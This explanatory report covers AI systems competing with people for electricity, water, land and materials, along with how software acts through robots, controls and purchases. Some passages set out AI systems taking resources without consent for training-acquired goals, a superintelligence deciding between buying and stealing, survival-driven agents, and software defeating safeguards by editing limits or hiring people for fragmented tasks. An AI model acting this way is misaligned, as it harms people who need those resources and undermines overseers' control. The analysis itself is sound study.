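# AI systems that act on the physical world and compete with people for scarce resources

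## What it means for software and people to compete for a resource

Most large AI systems run in data centres, which take up land, draw electricity and often use water for cooling. People need these resources too, and competition starts when total demand exceeds supply, even if nobody intends harm and no robots are involved. At present the competitor is nearly always a company that buys resources to run AI. Economists, game theorists and AI safety researchers also study cases in which software chooses the action, where either many devices draw on one supply or a single system takes resources for a goal no person gave it. These cases have different causes and remedies, but public discussion often treats them as the same.

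In 1863, long before computers, the English writer Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day hold supremacy over people. He made the prediction in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published in the Christchurch newspaper The Press and dated 13 June. Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because they would depend on people to feed them, repair them and build their successors. He thought this would last until machines could reproduce by themselves, which he considered a remote prospect. The letter nevertheless ends with a call to destroy every machine. The philosopher Huw Price drew a bleaker comparison, with gorillas, in a 2012 University of Cambridge article, *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*. Price said that gorillas are dying out although humans are not actively hostile to them. Humans control the places where gorillas live and shape those places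 to suit themselves.

### Systems, effectors and resources

A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data or reward rather than from rules a programmer wrote. An email spam filter, for example, learned its patterns from messages that people had already sorted. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 18 degrees follows a written rule, so it doesn't count. People can know less in advance about a learned system. The OECD's *What is AI?* explains the definition of an AI system that the organisation's member countries have agreed on, and notes that objectives can be implicit in training data, in which case the engineer may not know what they are.

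An effector is anything through which software changes the physical world. Roboticists use the word for hardware. *Effectors and Actuators*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, defines an effector as a device that affects the physical environment and lists wheels, grippers, welding guns and paint sprayers. An actuator is more specifically a device that turns a signal into motion, heat or flow, such as an electric motor. Questions about resources require the wider sense of effector, because software that can place an order or pay a courier can change who has what without controlling a motor. When a grocery app reorders milk, for example, the delivery driver is one of its effectors. The OECD's *How artificial intelligence works* partly adopts this wider sense, since it says the "actuators" of an AI system can be machines or people.

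A resource is rival if using it leaves less for others. An apple is rival, but a radio broadcast isn't, because an extra listener takes nothing from the rest. AI is partly rival. A trained model is a file that anyone who has it can copy for almost nothing, but each running copy competes with people because it occupies chips and draws power that nobody else can use at that moment.

A resource can be rival without being scarce. Two cars can never park in the same bay of a supermarket car park, but bays are scarce only when more drivers want one than there are bays, as on a Saturday morning. Economists often call anything scarce if it takes effort to produce, but here a resource is scarce when users together want more of it at the going price than is available. Scarcity varies by hour and place, so a national total for electricity is a poor guide to whether a particular town will be short.

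A shared pool is a limited supply that many can draw on and that is hard to exclude anyone from using. Groundwater under neighbouring farms is the usual example. Each pump lowers the water for every other well, and no farmer can fence off a share. A bag of flour bought by one person is also unavailable to others, but flour in a shop is not a shared pool because the shopkeeper keeps it until someone pays. Electricity has features of both. A utility can meter customers and disconnect them, so over a month it can control who uses power, as a shopkeeper controls who gets flour. But from minute to minute, customers switch things on without asking, and all of them draw on the same supply.

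### A town with 100 megawatts

Suppose a town has 100 megawatts of electricity supply and its homes need 60. A company then builds a computing site that would use 70, which brings total demand to 130 megawatts and leaves the town 30 short. The homes, the computing site, or both must go without those 30 megawatts. The homes could bear some or all of the loss in three ways: outbidding, overuse of a shared pool, and taking without consent.

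| What happens | Homes get | Site gets | Who makes the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's owner outbids the homes | 30 MW | 70 MW | People: a buyer and a seller |
| The homes outbid the site's owner | 60 MW | 40 MW | People: buyers and a seller |
| Everyone draws freely, then the grid operator cuts all users by the same fraction | 46 MW | 54 MW | Nobody decides the total; each user, person or software, decides its own draw |
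| Software cuts off homes to feed the site | 30 MW | 70 MW | The software, unless a person ordered it |

Outbidding means obtaining a resource lawfully by paying more for it than others can. The site's owner offers the utility a price that households can't match, the utility sells the owner 70 megawatts, and the homes are left with half of what they need. A learned system might place the bids, but people chose the budget and the purpose, and people agreed to sell. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (2025) gives a smaller example, in which someone uses an AI agent (software that carries out tasks on a user's behalf) to get tickets for a popular event and gains an advantage over rivals, who lose out. This is still a conflict between people, one of whom has a better tool. The paper separately discusses, as an assumption, "survival-driven" agents that would compete for computing resources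 and economic opportunities to keep themselves in existence.

Something close to the town example happened at Lake Tahoe in 2026. Carollo's *Nevada utility to Lake Tahoe* reported that Liberty Utilities, which serves 49,000 customers there, had to replace three quarters of its power supply in little more than a year. Its main supplier, NV Energy, would not continue their contract after May 2027, and has said that data centres are driving "unprecedented" demand. But in the Tahoe Daily Tribune's *Data centers and energy suppliers*, an NV Energy spokesperson described a long-standing understanding that Liberty would eventually secure its own transmission access and energy. If so, data centres may explain when the contract ends better than why it ends. On either account, people at a utility made the decision. The case is therefore about what companies buy and sell, and is not evidence of what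 AI systems do by themselves.

Users can overuse a shared resource without bidding against each other for it. Suppose the homes turn on their heaters on a cold evening while the software that schedules the site's work starts as many jobs as the chips can run. Demand climbs towards 130 megawatts, but only 100 are available. Overfishing can deplete a stock for years before anyone notices, but a grid has to match generation to use at every moment, so the operator must cut someone off quickly or risk a blackout in which everyone loses power. A uniform cut multiplies each user's demand by 100/130, or about 0.77, which leaves the homes with roughly 46 megawatts and the site with 54. No person or program decided that homes should go cold, though people had earlier decided to connect everything to one supply without agreeing on how to share it.

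*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts that this problem will spread as companies deploy agents that use or manage common resources, such as communication networks, roads and natural resources. It warns that without some way to govern the agents, these resources could quickly run out or become inaccessible to all but a few powerful actors. Only the first outcome is strictly overuse, since the second usually happens because those actors have bought or taken the resource.

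Taking without consent covers any case in which the holder of a resource has not agreed to give it up. In the town, software with access to the switching equipment disconnects half of the homes' supply, and the site runs at its full 70 megawatts. The homes get 30, as they did when the site's owner outbid them, so meter readings would be the same in both cases. The cases differ in whether anyone agreed, whether anyone got paid and what remedy the households have. If an employee ordered the disconnection, this is ordinary theft carried out with software. AI safety researchers worry more about the case in which no person chose the disconnection and the software arrived at it as a step towards a goal it had picked up in training.

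Saying that software "decides" something in such a case means only that the software's output determined what happened and that no person selected that outcome. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) likewise uses the "preferences" of AI systems in the model to summarise what those systems reliably do, without making any claim about their inner states.

The same AI system, with the same goal, could buy a resource in some circumstances and steal it in others. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) illustrates this with a small game. An AI system far more capable than any human exists to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. Buying the zinc at the market price gives the system a payoff *E*. Theft gives it *S* if people let it pass and −*P* if they punish it, where *S* > *E* > −*P*. People who let a theft pass suffer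 a harm *H*, while those who take the zinc back and punish the system lose *C*. Once a theft has happened, people punish it only if *C* is smaller than *H*. A system that can foresee this buys when *C* is smaller than *H*, because *E* is better than −*P*, and steals when *C* is larger, because *S* is better than *E*. The game assumes that people notice the theft, which may not hold for a system that capable. But it shows why knowing that a system has a dangerous goal isn't enough to predict whether it will buy or steal.

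### Five conditions for losing what people need

Most competition for resources is harmless, or at least ordinary. It becomes dangerous when people lose something they need and cannot get it back. Economists and AI researchers state the conditions for this separately, and no single work sets out all of them, so the list below is this report's own arrangement. The town provides a rough check on each condition, since changing any one of them should be enough to keep the homes at 60 megawatts.

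1. *Overlapping need*: both sides need the same good. If the site ran on its own generators, with fuel from elsewhere, the homes would keep their 60 megawatts (although the competition might just move to the fuel market). Mohseni lists land, energy and materials among the things people could lose to AI. Mohseni also cites the economics writer Noah Smith, who argues that well-paid jobs may survive for most people even if AI does every task better, because the total amount of AI is limited. Smith allows one exception. If energy can be turned into more computing, it could pay to starve people in order to make more AI.

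2. *Slow supply*: the supply cannot grow in time. A new 30-megawatt plant that opens before the site does would end the town's problem. At Lake Tahoe, the difficulty of building connections to the rest of California is part of the reason Liberty has leaned on a Nevada supplier since 2009. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied populations of AI devices that compete for things like charging slots and bandwidth. Diversity among the AI models and learning from reward made overload worse when the resource was scarce. With abundant supply, the same ingredients pushed overload close to zero.

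3. *Access*: the system can obtain the good through money, permission or physical means. A site without a grid connection gets nothing, however capable its software. The kind of access also narrows down the route. Outbidding takes money, while overuse takes only a connection that somebody has already approved. For taking, the software needs control of a switch or an account, or a person willing to act for it.

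4. *No stopping point*: nothing in the system's goals or instructions stops it at what people need. An instruction to hold the site to 40 megawatts whenever homes run short would protect the homes, provided the software reliably followed it. So would a job that finishes early and frees the power. Mohseni's result about how closely an AI's goals would have to match people's relies on the opposite case, a "premise of insatiable goals". On this premise, as AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from one more unit of resources grows without bound relative to the value people would get from that unit. Part of the support comes from the theory of instrumental goals, according to which extra resources help with almost any open-ended aim. The rest is an assumption, and Mohseni labels it as one.

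5. *Weak protection*: people cannot refuse, outbid the system or withdraw something it depends on. The town could pass a rule that serves homes first, or pay the higher price out of taxes. The technicians who keep the site running could threaten to walk out. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) reports a possibility raised by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz in which several of these protections fail together. AI that replaces human labour and multiplies rapidly could make basic necessities unaffordable, and could leave people too weak to preserve their property rights.

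Researchers disagree most about weak protection. Thompson is fairly hopeful, arguing that the worst outcome needs three things at once: people cannot impose credible sanctions, they have no rival system to flee to, and the AI is short-sighted. A patient system would leave people enough to go on producing, since it can't take next year's zinc if nobody mines it. This is Butler's argument in economic form, and like the original, it holds only while people produce something the system needs. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, test Butler's idea with an evolutionary model and find that an AI's dependence on people isn't enough to protect them, even while it lasts. People must also direct their help towards the AI systems that benefit them. Otherwise systems that contribute nothing receive the same support without expending anything in return, and they spread.

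Some of the five conditions concern AI more than others. The town's engineers could check for overlapping need and slow supply using a demand forecast and a construction schedule, without examining the software. All five can hold even when no learned system decides anything. They would hold, for example, if a company had enough money and no reason to stop at 40 megawatts, and the town had no rule that put homes first.

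## How software in a data centre moves things in the physical world

Access, the third of the five conditions, is mostly an engineering question. How much a program in a data centre can obtain depends on which effectors people have connected to it and what each connection lets it do.

### One command, from sensor to motor

Suppose a wheeled robot in a warehouse has to fetch a red box, and the model that directs it runs in a data centre 500 kilometres away. The robot's sensor, a camera, takes a picture. A radio on the robot sends the picture to the data centre through the warehouse's wireless network and the internet. The model uses the picture and the request for a red box to compute an instruction, such as "go forward two metres, then turn left". The instruction travels back to a local controller, a small computer on the robot, which works out how much current each wheel motor needs. The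 motors, which are the robot's actuators, turn the wheels. The camera then takes a new picture, and the loop starts again.

The new picture matters because commands rarely have exactly the intended effect. If the wheels slip by 2% and nothing corrects the error, the robot is a metre out of place after 50 metres. With a new picture every metre, the error grows to only about 2 centimetres before the next instruction can correct it. A heating system uses the same kind of loop, with a thermometer in place of the camera and a valve in place of the wheels.

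Customers can already rent a remote model to control their robots. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service in which a customer uploads examples of a task, the company adapts its model to them, and the model sends instructions to the customer's robot over the internet. Most early uses, in places from Japan to Switzerland, ran the model on remote computers, and some of those customers had network problems.

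### What has to run on the device

The trip to the data centre and back, plus the time the model takes to compute, delays every response. Meanwhile the machine keeps following its last instruction, so the distance it covers before it can respond is its speed multiplied by the delay. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, a robot moving at 1 metre a second travels 10 centimetres, and a car moving at 30 metres a second travels 3 metres before it starts to brake. If a robot must not travel more than 1 centimetre before it responds, the same delay limits its speed to 10 centimetres a second.

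The average delay can also mislead, because networks sometimes stall. If one reply in a thousand takes two seconds, the car covers 60 metres before that reply arrives. These delays matter little for slow processes. A water tank that takes an hour to fill gains less than 0.003% of its capacity in a tenth of a second, so software on another continent could control its inlet valve.

Humanoid robots need to make both fast and slow decisions. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the California robot maker Figure, describes a controller with three layers. The slowest interprets the scene and puts the steps of a task in order. A faster layer turns camera images and touch readings into target positions for every joint, 200 times a second. The fastest handles balance and contact, and sends commands to the actuators 1,000 times a second. A remote model might take 100 milliseconds to reply, enough time for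 the fastest layer to send 100 commands, and a robot that had to wait for the reply could already be falling over.

Designers usually keep balance, emergency stops and force limits on the device, and run tasks remotely if they need broad knowledge and can tolerate a delay. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, February 2026), a survey for the research group Epoch AI, noted that Figure had connected its robots to OpenAI's models for jobs like working out what needs doing and where objects belong.

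This division protects people from accidents more than from bad instructions. A local controller can stop a robot from hitting someone, but it will keep the robot steady whether the robot is carrying its owner's box or a neighbour's.

### Four kinds of effector

Robots get most of the attention, but they are often not the easiest way for software to affect who has what.

| Effector | Reach | Speed | Cost |
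|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial and building controls | Equipment that someone has already connected, from one pump to a city's water supply | Milliseconds to minutes | Very low per command, once the equipment exists |
| Robots and vehicles | Objects near the machine or along its route | Often slower than a person at handling objects | High to buy, moderate to run |
| Purchases and contracts | Anything that someone will sell | Seconds to order, days or years to deliver | The price of the good |
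| People hired by software | Nearly any physical task that a person will agree to do | Minutes to days | Wages or a fee |

A single command to an industrial control system can move far more of a resource than a robot can. A mechanical digger shifts one scoop at a time, whereas one command to the switching equipment in the town would cut 30 megawatts from its homes. The main question is how much of this equipment people let AI control directly. Nine government agencies from seven countries addressed this in *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*. "Operational technology" means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The US and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, led the work, and the US National Security Agency, another of the nine, announced it in a press release on 3 December 2025 (NSA, 2025).

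The agencies sort a plant's equipment into levels. Sensors and actuators are at level 0 and local controllers at level 1. Levels 2 and 3 hold the systems that staff use to supervise a process or a whole site, and levels 4 and 5 are business networks. Companies typically use language models only at the top two levels, on data exported from the plant, and use smaller predictive models lower down. Some modern level 1 controllers already run small trained models that spot faults, balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state. These models can act without human approval, but only over a narrow range, such as balancing the load between two pumps without controlling how much water a town gets.

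The software has less freedom in the agencies' examples of predictive maintenance. A model with read-only access to a plant's data estimates when equipment will fail, for instance that a generator will break down in 30 days, and staff decide when to repair it. But staff who follow the model's advice without checking it are in effect carrying out its decisions, and the agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI reduces human oversight. AHA (2025), a notice from the American Hospital Association, recommends the same guidance to hospitals for energy control, heating and ventilation, and life-safety systems.

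In one documented case, a company called Actor, which Physical Intelligence lists among its partners, runs a wheel loader on a commercial job in Utah. The loader has no operator in its cab as it scoops up material and tips it into a dump truck. The software controls the digging and loading, while people choose the site and the job. Someone may also be supervising remotely.

Robots that handle objects are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, according to Rivière and Denain, although a robot that works 20 hours a day makes up some of the difference. Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot that unloads heavy boxes from containers, costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000, and an employee still has to bring it to the right place.

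Software that can make purchases can obtain anything that somebody is willing to supply, including the use of robots. *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026), a press release from the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, reports that paying for transport and logistics robots as a service is already the dominant business model in the United States. Software with a budget could therefore obtain a robot's work without anyone buying a robot. What the software may decide alone depends on its user's permission. A grocery app might choose the brand of milk and the delivery time but need approval for any order above £50. Even then, the software controls only the order, and the shop can decline it.

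People are the most versatile means by which software can act on the physical world. They can climb stairs, open unfamiliar doors and improvise, but unlike a motor they can also refuse a task or ask who it is for. Amazon's Vulcan, a warehouse arm that picks and stows items, is a modest example of software directing human work. Rivière and Denain report that Vulcan works at close to human speed and calls for a person in the rare cases when it can't handle an item. The software determines when to call for help, but Amazon hired the helper and defined the job. A program that could post jobs and pay strangers would be much freer to direct people, particularly if it split a task into pieces that each looked harmless to the worker doing it.

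### Robot models and the number of robots

Until recently, a robot that folded towels needed software written or trained for that job. Developers now more often adapt a general-purpose robot model that has learned from many tasks and machines. A common type is the vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction in words and produces movements. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's most capable model of this type on 10 November. InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous* (2026) lists learning speed and safer operation in unstructured surroundings among the model's aims. Google also has a reasoning model for robots, which *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents as a large advance in understanding video, using software tools and getting several robots to work together.

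Two results from 2026 indicate how general these models have become. Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes that were new to the robots. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots completed the whole task in 56% of trials, against 9% for a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model learned to fold clothes using small, hobby-grade hardware, then folded them with two industrial arms. According to *Physical Intelligence* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), the model's training data included those arms doing other tasks, but never folding.

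A 56% success rate is a big advance on 9%, but it is still far from dependable. If each trial succeeds or fails independently, the robot completes three such tasks in a row only about 18% of the time (0.56³). Rivière and Denain put the reliability of the best warehouse picking and unloading robots above 99%, which gives at least 97% for three in a row. Those robots can have a warehouse built around them, whereas a home robot has to work in homes that all differ.

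Many robots are already in use, but most are not of this general kind. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, with more than 600,000 installed that year, 59% of them in China. In a separate federation sample, 238 suppliers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots and 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025. These figures count sales rather than robots in use, so they should not be added to the 5 million. Full-size humanoids accounted for only about 7,000 sales, and most current uses of humanoids are specialised and often need a remote human operator. According to Rivière and Denain, the large majority of industrial robots follow scripted routines or a human operator. Amazon has more than a million robotic units, most with limited autonomy.

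### One software change, many robots

Robot software can be hacked like any other software, and many robots may share the same flaw. An attacker who found such a flaw could redirect all of them at once. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, September 2025), a paper from the US research organisation RAND, argues that millions of robots could become "a software update away" from serving an attacker. The paper's main concern is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, because it could make hacking easier and let one attacker direct many machines. The attacker might be a criminal, a state or an AI system outside human control, and the harm could range from intimidating one person to damaging infrastructure across a region.

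The paper is about violence and sabotage, but its argument also applies to resources, because whoever controls a fleet of machines can use it to carry things away or keep people out. For now, though, "millions" overstates the danger. The paper is most concerned with robots that combine mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing to run AGI, and few machines have even the first two. New software wouldn't let a welding arm leave the factory floor, for example. The paper acknowledges that a hacked Roomba (a robot vacuum cleaner) could do much less harm than a hacked humanoid.

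Their framework for managing the risk is a pyramid with three layers. At the base, manufacturers design robots to be safe, for instance by making them move to a safe spot when something fails and by having people monitor hazardous steps. The middle layer is security against both physical tampering and hacking. The top layer is law and regulation, including liability for manufacturers, mandatory standards and bans on the riskiest combinations of features. How strict the rules are would depend on where the robot works. They would usually allow a robot vacuum in homes and offices, but not in a military command centre.

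Much of the paper's advice is to prefer specialised robots. It applies a principle from computer security called least functionality, which means giving a machine only the features its job requires. A robot that never has to grip anything should have no hands, and a gardening robot should be slow enough not to hurt anyone it bumps into. The π0.7 result suggests that it will be hard to keep software specialised, since developers can adapt one general model to many bodies. Specialised hardware limits a robot more firmly, because a vacuum cleaner can't lift a box whichever model controls it.

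Cloud services weaken two of the paper's other proposals. Vermeer and colleagues argue that a robot without the hardware to run a large model is less useful to an AI-enabled attacker, and they suggest allowing software updates only while a robot is plugged in at an authorised charging station. Neither measure helps much with a robot that gets its instructions over the internet, because it needs little computing power of its own and the company can replace the model in the data centre without changing the robot's software. Physical Intelligence offers such rapid updates as a benefit to customers. Vermeer and colleagues also suggest banning wireless signals from anyone except an authorised controller, which would work for these robots unless the attacker had taken over the controller. However, a company that directs many robots from one place can stop sending instructions to all of them at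 once, which is useful if they come to rest safely when the signal ends.

The paper acknowledges that few, if any, general restrictions on robots' capabilities would come without an economic cost, because the same hands that make a robot dangerous also let it load a dishwasher. Bans are also hard to enforce, since inspectors would have to check huge numbers of machines and a manufacturer could obey the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. According to the paper, the benefits of robots will probably outweigh the risks in most settings, and existing security practices could reduce those risks if companies applied them properly.

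### What keeps software away from a resource

The most dependable limits are those that software cannot change. A mechanical interlock prevents an action unless some condition holds. The door switch in a microwave oven, for example, cuts the power when someone opens the door. In the town, if changing the homes' supply required a person to turn a key, a program could not change it without persuading the person with the key. Factories have long used cages and laser tripwires to keep people away from robot arms. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* points out that this works when engineers can map an arm's path in advance, but not when a robot makes its plan as it goes. Limits on speed and force still apply to such a robot.

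Spending limits restrict software's ability to buy things and hire people, but they have to cover its total spending. A cap of £100 per order would still allow 1,000 orders totalling £100,000. Similarly, software with 20 accounts could spend £10,000 a day under a daily cap of £500 per account. Caps also don't control what the software buys. In a shortage, £500 could be enough to buy the last generator in a shop.

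Separate permissions keep any one program from having access to every system. The software that schedules a computing site's jobs needs data on available power, but not a password for the switching equipment. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to push data out of a plant to the AI system, so that the system has no persistent connection back in. They also advise logging the AI's actions under its own identity, separate from those of staff and other machines. Otherwise, investigators may be unable to tell whether a person or a program closed a valve.

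Several safeguards are much stronger than one only if no single fault can defeat them all. Suppose a spending limit and a human approver each miss a bad order once in 100 times. If they fail independently, a bad order gets past both once in 10,000 times. But if the software can edit the spending limit and also writes the summary that the approver reads, one fault could defeat both, and bad orders could get through closer to once in 100 times.

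The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They advise against letting AI actively control equipment without a person involved, partly because of delay and partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Fast escalation also limits what that person can do. An operator has days to spot a mistake in a maintenance schedule but may have less than a second to spot one in a fast process. For fast processes, the agencies recommend safety thresholds and independent sensor readings that bring a person in before the equipment reaches a dangerous state.

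The agencies also want every process that uses AI to be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual operation. They warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run the plant manually, and they recommend training people to check AI output against other evidence, including vibration, voltage and what they can see or hear for themselves. They say operators should be able to switch off the AI features that suppliers build into equipment, and should ask whether the equipment can run without a constant connection to the supplier's cloud.

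Maintenance limits software's access to machines more slowly. Motors wear out, sensors get dirty and batteries lose capacity, so software that controls a machine depends on people to keep the machine working. Vermeer and colleagues identify a danger that would come before AI could do without those people, if it ever can. If robots take over much of the repair work, too few trained people may be left to restore essential services after the robots fail.

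## The electricity, water, land and chips that computing now takes

Anyone can look up evidence of two of the five conditions, overlapping need and slow supply, in sources such as meter readings, auction prices and waiting lists for equipment. In some places, data centres already meet both. But people and companies make all the purchases, so these figures are evidence about demand and supply, not about AI systems acting on their own.

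### Electricity

The International Energy Agency estimates in its April 2026 report, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. That is an average draw of about 55 gigawatts.

The report's central projection for 2030 is 950 TWh, about 3% of world demand, which implies a share of 1.5% to 2% in 2025. The IEA's November outlook, *The Stated Policies Scenario* (2026), raises the 2030 figure to about 1,000 TWh. A country with that demand would rank sixth in the world for power use, according to PBS News' *Energy, water use and pollution of AI and data centers* (2026).

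These totals include data centres that mostly handle things like email, banking and video. The IEA expects electricity use by AI-focused centres to triple by 2030, and *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a set of IEA slides, shows use by conventional centres growing by 40%. Together with the totals, these growth rates imply that AI-focused centres used roughly 170 TWh in 2025, about a third of the total, and will use a little over half by 2030.

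AI's electricity use depends heavily on what people do with it. The energy needed for a given task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. But making a video or running an agent on a long task can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a text reply.

Supply grows more slowly than demand from computing. According to the IEA, the capacity of the most advanced AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months. Further building faces delays of years, according to Kauf, because of waits for equipment and infrastructure that include gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, so a utility that wants one for a town's power station now queues with many more buyers.

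Some data-centre developers plan to build their own gas-fired plants rather than wait for a grid connection. Kauf puts the planned capacity of these plants in the United States at 47 gigawatts, but developers have started clearing land or building for only about a fifth of the projects. The IEA estimates that a site relying on its own generators must build 30% to 70% more capacity than its demand, because it needs spares. The agency expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. The owners of these plants will still compete with utilities for turbines and fuel.

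### From a new data centre to a household bill

Most households bear the cost of competing with data centres indirectly, through the rules of their regional grid. The best-documented example is PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid and wholesale electricity market across 13 Mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and Washington, DC. Its independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates how much data centres add to costs.

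A large new load affects bills in five steps:

1. A developer asks the local utility for a connection, and PJM adds the expected demand to its forecast for the whole region.
2. PJM works out how much capacity it will need at the busiest time, plus a reserve. Capacity is a commitment to be available in a given year, and suppliers get paid for it separately from the electricity they generate. PJM's target reserve is 20%, enough to keep expected shortages to one day in ten years.
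3. PJM buys the capacity in an auction, normally three years ahead. Power station owners make offers, and so do customers willing to cut their use on request. PJM accepts the cheapest offers that meet its needs and pays every successful bidder the same price.
4. Utilities pay for the capacity and recover the money from their customers, under rules that differ by state.
5. The local utility may also have to build lines and substations for the new site. It recovers that cost over many years through network charges, and other customers pay part of it unless the state's rules assign it all to the site.

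Because of step 3, a modest increase in demand can raise the total bill sharply. Suppose 100 sellers each offer one megawatt for $30 a day, and the next cheapest seller wants $300. A grid that needs 100 megawatts pays $3,000 a day. If a data centre raises the need to 101 megawatts, every seller gets $300 and the total rises to $30,300. PJM's auction works in basically the same way, though it softens the jump by capping the price and buying somewhat less as the price rises.

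A megawatt of capacity cost $28.92 a day for the year from June 2024 and $269.92 a day for the following year, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The table combines PJM's prices with the data-centre demand in each forecast, taken from Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026).

| Year of supply (from June) | Data-centre demand in the forecast | Price per megawatt per day | Total charges |
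|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 7,927 MW | $269.92 | $14.7 billion |
| 2026/27 | 11,993 MW | $329.17 | $16.1 billion |
| 2027/28 | 17,071 MW | $333.44 | $16.4 billion |
| 2028/29 | 21,470 MW | $325.00 | $16.4 billion |

The monitor attributes $29.4 billion of these charges, or 46% of the four-year total, to data centres. For 2028/29 alone, the figure is $6.3 billion, or 38%. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reported that forecast data centre demand beyond that of existing sites accounted for $21.3 billion of the cost in the first three of these auctions. If a planned site never opens, PJM will already have bought capacity for it, but the site will pay none of the cost.

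Data centres explain only part of the rise in prices. RTO Insider quotes the monitor as attributing $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion for 2025/26 to them. The remaining $5.4 billion is more than double the previous year's total of $2.2 billion. For 2025/26, PJM also changed how it rates the reliability of power stations, which affected how much capacity each one could sell. PJM warns that $16.4 billion is not the full cost to customers, because some utilities own power stations or have separate contracts that shield them from the auction price.

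The monitor also estimates that wholesale power, which cost an average of $114.50 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026, would have cost $103.40 without data centres' effect on capacity charges. A household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $10 more a month if its utility passed on the full difference. Utility Dive (2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the year through July, $10.48 per megawatt-hour, or 9% of the wholesale cost.

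Wholesale power cost 50% more in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, although total demand rose by only 2.5%. Capacity costs accounted for about a third of the increase, and the price of the electricity itself accounted for most of the rest. That price reached $155 per megawatt-hour in January but was between $40 and $48 from March to June, so a short winter spike raised the average considerably. Joseph Bowring, the monitor's president, said in Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026) that data centres had also raised energy and transmission costs. The $10 a month does not include those increases.

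Network charges have risen much less so far, with transmission costing 5.6% more per megawatt-hour than a year earlier. These charges could keep rising for longer, because utilities recover the cost of a line over decades. The IEA points out that data centre developers often request a larger connection than they need at first and fill it gradually. If a utility builds for 70 megawatts and the site uses only 20, other customers may have to pay for some of the unused capacity.

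Few new power stations have appeared, although higher prices are meant to attract them. In the July 2026 auction, new power stations and upgrades to existing ones provided only 525 megawatts. PJM finished 6,831 megawatts short of its target, with a reserve of 14.7% instead of 20%, so it will have less to fall back on when power stations fail or demand is unusually high. The auction took place only about 23 months before the supply year, which left little time to build anything. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, argues that obstacles outside the market prevent new supply from arriving at the necessary speed and scale. If this is right, raising the price further would cost households more without adding much electricity.

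Homes on the PJM grid still get their full supply of electricity, but they pay more for it, and the grid has less spare capacity to guard against a shortage. This is much milder than the long-run possibility that machines outbid people for basic goods.

### Water

Data centres use water directly when they cool their servers by evaporation, and indirectly because many of the power stations that supply them need water for cooling. *Water & Data Centers*, a paper by Water Foundation, an American organisation that funds water campaigns, puts the direct consumption of US data centres at 17 to 19 billion gallons (64 to 72 billion litres) a year. For a population of about 340 million, that is roughly a gallon per person per week, less than one flush of a typical toilet. The paper also cites an estimate that generating the data centres' electricity consumed 211 billion gallons in 2023, or about 12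 gallons per person per week.

Data centres' direct water consumption could reach 60 to 110 billion gallons by 2030, at least three times the present amount. The amount depends largely on the cooling system. Evaporative cooling, which is common in newer, larger centres, consumes a lot of water. Air cooling and closed-loop liquid cooling need far less, but they can use more electricity, which may increase water use at a power station elsewhere.

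Water shortages, like electricity shortages, depend on the local supply. Suppose a waterworks can deliver 10 million gallons a day and residents use 9 million on the hottest days. A data centre that needs 2 million gallons on those days would leave the town 1 million short, however small the centre's share of national use. Such shortages are a realistic concern because two-thirds of new data-centre construction since 2022 has been in areas that already had high water stress (high demand relative to the available supply).

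Municipal systems supply 97% of data centres' water, so the centres usually share pipes and treatment plants with homes. A town may need years to drill new wells or enlarge a treatment plant, and the Water Foundation warns that residents can end up paying for the work instead of the developer. The organisation wants communities to be able to reject projects, so it isn't neutral, but its national figures are too low to exaggerate the problem much, and its argument depends mainly on where companies build.

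### Land

Companies are developing nearly 3,000 data centres in the United States, according to the Water Foundation. Even if each took up 200 acres, they would cover only about 0.03% of the country. But developers need sites with good electricity and data connections, and many prefer to be near a city. Kauf reports that 19 of the 21 large AI data centres under construction in the country are within 65 kilometres of a city with at least 100,000 people.

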